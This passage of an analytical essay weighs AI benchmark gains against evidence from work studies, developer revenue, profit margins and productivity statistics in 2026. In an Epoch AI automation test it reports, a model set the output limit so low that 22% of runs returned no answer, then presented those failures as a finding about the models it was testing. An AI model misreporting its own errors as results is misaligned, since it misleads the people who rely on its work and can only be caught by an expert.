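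Both results depend on human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.3% that human evaluators gave it. The human verdicts deserve some caution too. The organisers report that evaluators agreed 94% of the time, but only 2.5% of projects pass, and two people who each passed that share at random would agree about 95% of the time.

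Neither benchmark covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on both to rise along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants, but the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need a conversation with the client.

### Why work has gained less than test scores

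AI became more useful at work over this period. Newer coding tools led to more releases than older ones, and newer models completed more freelance projects. The most direct evidence is METR's pilot, in which people worked 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on text-based tasks. It found that performance was improving gradually across many kinds of work, not in sudden jumps on a few.

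The measured gains at work look small compared with those on tests. METR's time horizon rose about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the whole series of AI coding tools raised software releases by 30%. There is no reason to expect these figures to match, because a model that can handle tasks 200 times as long does not save 200 times as much work. But the studies give reasons why so much of the improvement on tests does not carry over to work.

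Human review has the strongest support as an explanation, at least in software. Both field studies found much more code than finished or carefully checked work, as we would expect if review is a slow step. The studies also support the idea that real work has requirements that tests leave out. Maintainers rejected working code because it did not fit their projects, and AI helped less in older code, which has more conventions and dependencies to respect.

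The effect of work habits is harder to judge. He and colleagues found that the heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. If heavy use causes the gain, much of the benefit of existing models will come only when people change how they work. But productive people may use AI more because they have more to do. The researchers also found no sign that AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after each new model release. This is weak evidence that better models did not help, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the release of Opus 4.6.

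Poor reliability also limits how much work people can hand over. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on Epoch AI's own work tasks, yet every piece of work would have had to be revised or rejected. In one experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Someone at Epoch would have needed enough expertise to catch the mistake. Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now leave part of that work to AI.

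## Adoption, revenue and productivity statistics

When people give part of their work to a model, as Epoch AI's staff now do with some charts, adoption, revenue and productivity statistics can respond at very different times. Adoption rises as soon as people try the model, and the developer's revenue rises within weeks once they pay for it. The hours saved raise national productivity only when employers turn them into more output or fewer paid hours, which can take years. All three statistics also depend on prices, competition and management, so they are weaker evidence of a model's capabilities than a good test.

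### Users and revenue

Stanford HAI reports that nearly 53% of people use generative AI, and that it spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs* puts the figure for organisations at 88%. Such surveys usually count an organisation if any part of it uses AI, so a firm whose marketing team drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has rebuilt its back office around AI. The 88% figure also has little room to rise, however much the models improve.

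Revenue has no such ceiling. Todd calculated growth for the leading developers up to early 2026, leaving out Google because its AI income is hard to separate from the rest. The last row of this table extends the series using the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Period | Revenue growth, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2-fold |
| 2025 | 4.7-fold |
| Early 2026 | 8-fold |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 4.6-fold |

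Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50%. Their combined revenue grew by about 47% in three months, a rate that would multiply it 4.6-fold over a year. These figures are only roughly comparable with Todd's, because he seems to have used run rates, which reflect growth sooner than quarterly revenue does.

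The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's run rate, which is recent revenue extended to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan (cited in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that the company adds a forecast of customers' usage to its subscription income, which would make the $50 billion partly a prediction.

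### Revenue as a measure of capability

Revenue is a poor guide to whether AI progress is accelerating. Revenue growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, while the record on Epoch's capability index rose by about 16 points in 2024 and only about 12 in 2025. Todd, when assessing whether progress was accelerating, called revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. He argues that if companies pay more for AI, it is probably doing something more useful for them, which is sensible as an argument about usefulness.

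Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so Todd also suggested, as a test, watching whether Anthropic kept up its pace once it had caught up with OpenAI. It did not, and in the third quarter the two companies' revenues grew at nearly the same rate. METR's assessment of Anthropic's internal data pointed to faster progress on well-specified tasks, whereas revenue growth, if used as a measure of capability, would have suggested that the company's progress slowed sharply that summer.

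Several factors other than model capability could have slowed Anthropic's sales growth. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue. Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%. Todd had warned that there was too little computing power for the company to keep growing as it had in early 2026, and by the third quarter Anthropic was renting expensive short-term capacity. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation.

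Revenue can also grow without models doing better work. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token. These customers pay for an agent's mistakes as well as its finished work, so a model that used twice as many tokens for the same job would bring in more money, at least until customers noticed.

OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn show how far sales and test results can diverge. Forlini reports that some early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and that one would not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. OpenAI was also losing ground to Google and Anthropic, and when a customer switches to a competitor's better model, OpenAI's revenue falls even if AI progress has not plateaued.

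### The case that AI is not paying off

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has made the best-documented case against AI's economic value so far. In October 2026, Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* concluded that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the data behind this conclusion. Inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins are rising at the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large technology companies, but flat across the rest of the S&P 500. A productivity measure from the San Francisco Federal Reserve shows no lift from AI. Data from the payments company Ramp show venture-funded startups buying more and more tokens, while Slok sees mainstream companies starting to treat tokens as a cost to control.

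According to Slok's July figures, reported in Fortune (2026), the Magnificent Seven's margins rose from about 15% in early 2023 to 25% in early 2026, while the other companies' margins stayed near 10%. If AI had greatly reduced costs across the economy, at least some of the savings should have appeared as profit.

Margins are a poor way to detect smaller savings, however. If a company with a 10% margin uses AI to cut all its costs by 1%, its margin rises to only 10.9%, and competition may then force it to pass the saving on to customers. Other factors can easily outweigh a change of that size. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, notes that health care margins have halved since 2015, a period mostly before ChatGPT.

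The Magnificent Seven are also a poor example of what AI does for its users. Nvidia sells chips for AI, and the large cloud companies rent computing power to AI developers, so part of the group's profit comes from other companies' spending on AI rather than from using it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Are the AI Boom’s Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?* (2026) adds that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet cut staff after the hiring boom of 2020 to 2022, which raises revenue per worker even if nobody works faster. The flat results outside the group are therefore better evidence for Slok's case than the contrast with Big Tech.

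Slok attributes the low returns partly to mainstream companies not needing the latest model and not being willing to pay for it. If he is right, better models would not help these companies much, and low returns are weak evidence about whether models are improving. He also argues that intelligence in business is mostly judgement, and compares AI to a great calculator. Profit margins cannot establish that claim, because it is about capability. Tests such as Epoch's, in which models' work still needed an expert to catch serious mistakes, are more relevant.

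The AI100 panel concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". Constantin reports that the panel found no effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, while investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms. This does not independently confirm Slok's conclusion, because both looked at the same kinds of figures.

The developers also lose money, though in very different amounts. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Slok's estimate that companies making models and applications had an operating margin of −59%, and his conclusion that investors, not customers, were funding the boom's profits. Landymore reports that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, more than its revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, or about 3% of revenue, but it would have made an operating profit without $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

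### Marcus and Zitron

In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) argues that developers use such similar methods and data that none can keep a lead, which causes price wars and makes profits hard to earn. This argument has held up fairly well, since OpenAI has lost its dominance and Anthropic has cut prices.

Marcus recalls warning that language models were unreliable, and writes that studies showing a lack of return on investment seem "to bear that out". Unreliable models could produce poor returns, but so could untrained staff or slow human review. Direct tests of reliability are much better evidence for his claim, and some of them support it.

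Marcus also treats falling share prices as a sign that the bubble is popping. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had fallen 54%. But he attributes the downturn largely to trouble at Nvidia and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, neither of which made any model worse. He thought Anthropic would be lucky to be valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public. It went public at that valuation later in November, and by 4 December its shares were 45% above the offer price.

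The technology writer Zitron (2026) opens *AI Is Slowing Down* with financing, arguing that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He estimates that 190 gigawatts of planned data centres will cost $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, at $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt. The correct product is $15 trillion to $19 trillion, which makes the funding problem look worse, although developers would probably cancel many of these projects if the money ran short.

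In June, Zitron wrote that Anthropic needed annual revenue of $174 billion by 2029 to pay for about $375 billion in computing commitments. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it would reach that target by growing about 37% a year for three years. However, Nolan reports that Anthropic's spending commitments have since reached $895.4 billion, so it now needs considerably more revenue than Zitron estimated.

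A funding crisis could still slow or stall AI progress by leaving companies unable to pay for larger training runs, but that future risk is not evidence that a stall has already begun.

### Why gains could come late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. According to Climateer Invest (2025), JPMorgan strategists consider what followed to be the most instructive precedent for AI. Between the mid-1990s and early 2000s, American labour productivity growth rose to 3% a year, nearly double its earlier pace. Technology companies gained first, and productivity in computers and electronics grew by 21% a year in the five years to 1999. Slok's data, which show gains in technology and very little elsewhere, are consistent with an early stage of the same process, but also with a boom whose benefits never spread.

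Electricity took even longer. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, decades after the technology became available, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings around the flow of work.

Measured productivity can fall when firms first adopt AI, an effect that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The firm assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to 95. Statisticians count all 100 workers' hours but not the value of the new way of working, so productivity appears to drop by 5%. If the five return to their usual work the next year and the redesign makes everyone 10% more productive, output rises to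 110. Measured productivity then rises by 16%, which overstates the improvement.

The initial fall in productivity that the J-curve predicts is not by itself evidence that AI will raise productivity later, because a useless technology would also produce it. In February, Slok allowed for both possibilities, writing "Maybe there is a J‑curve effect for AI" and then "Maybe not" (Fortune, 2026).

Company accounts from the first half of 2026 also include almost no effect from Claude Fable 5, because it reached the general public only in June. Slok expects regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing processes to slow firms down further. He worries that share prices assume quick returns. Late gains would still show that AI is useful, but they might come too late for investors. Delay is not inevitable, however, since merged code changes per developer doubled within a year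 at the software company that told its developers to double their output.

### Benefits that national accounts leave out

GDP mostly counts what people pay for, and many people use AI tools that are free or nearly free. Virtual Uncle relays Stanford's estimate that American consumers got $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they paid by early 2026, up from $112 billion in early 2025. Researchers usually estimate such benefits by asking people how much they would accept to give up a product, so the figures are uncertain.

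The increase of $60 billion is about 0.2% of an economy of roughly $31 trillion. Including it would raise measured growth slightly, but it is far too small for its omission to hide a productivity boom.

Competition can also force companies to pass their gains on to customers. Fortune (2026) suggests that AI's benefits may appear as cheaper, more abundant output instead of measured productivity growth. If AI halves the cost of a report and firms halve the price, their margins may not change. Competition explains flat margins better than flat productivity, because productivity statistics should still record the gain if statisticians measure the fall in price correctly. That is difficult when the quality of the reports changes too.

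### What the productivity data can rule out

Productivity is the amount of goods and services people produce per hour, adjusted for inflation (Baker, *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*). Some recent American figures look encouraging. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the economy grew 2.2% in 2025 while employment grew only 0.1%, so output per worker rose about 2.1%.

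It is harder to show that AI caused the productivity growth. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the pattern across sectors looks more like firms shedding workers they had kept on in 2020 and 2021 in the hope that demand would recover. According to Slashdot, Brynjolfsson, who is more optimistic, called the trends suggestive in February but said confirming them would take several more periods of sustained growth.

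Building AI also raises GDP whether or not anyone benefits from using it, since a data centre counts as investment when a company builds it. The San Francisco Fed's measure, total factor productivity, partly avoids this problem by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. With typical weights, the calculation is roughly:

productivity growth = output growth − ⅔ × labour growth − ⅓ × capital growth

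If output grows by 2.2%, labour by 0.1% and capital by 3%, total factor productivity grows by about 1.1%. The Fed also adjusts this figure for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The lack of any visible rise in October 2026 is therefore stronger evidence for Slok's view than flat profit margins are.

AI could still have had a moderate effect on productivity. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman Sachs had found no meaningful effect on productivity across the economy but gains of about 30% in two areas. If those areas made up 5% of all work, total productivity would be 1.5% higher. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If AI had made half of all work 30% more productive, the total would be 15% higher, which economists would be very likely to notice. The data therefore rule out an economic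 transformation so far, but not gains in a small share of work as large as those in the studies of programmers.

Employment data may be starting to show an effect outside technology. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's finding that, outside manufacturing, American industries where more firms use AI now have slower employment growth and higher unemployment. The correlation is statistically significant, but industries that overhired after the pandemic may also have adopted AI sooner. Stanford HAI found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, but found no large-scale job losses overall.

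Goldman expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits, partly by disrupting the labour market. According to CSIS, the Congressional Budget Office added a productivity gain from AI to its baseline forecast for the first time in February 2026. Projections of American government revenue now depend partly on an improvement that economists have not yet been able to measure.
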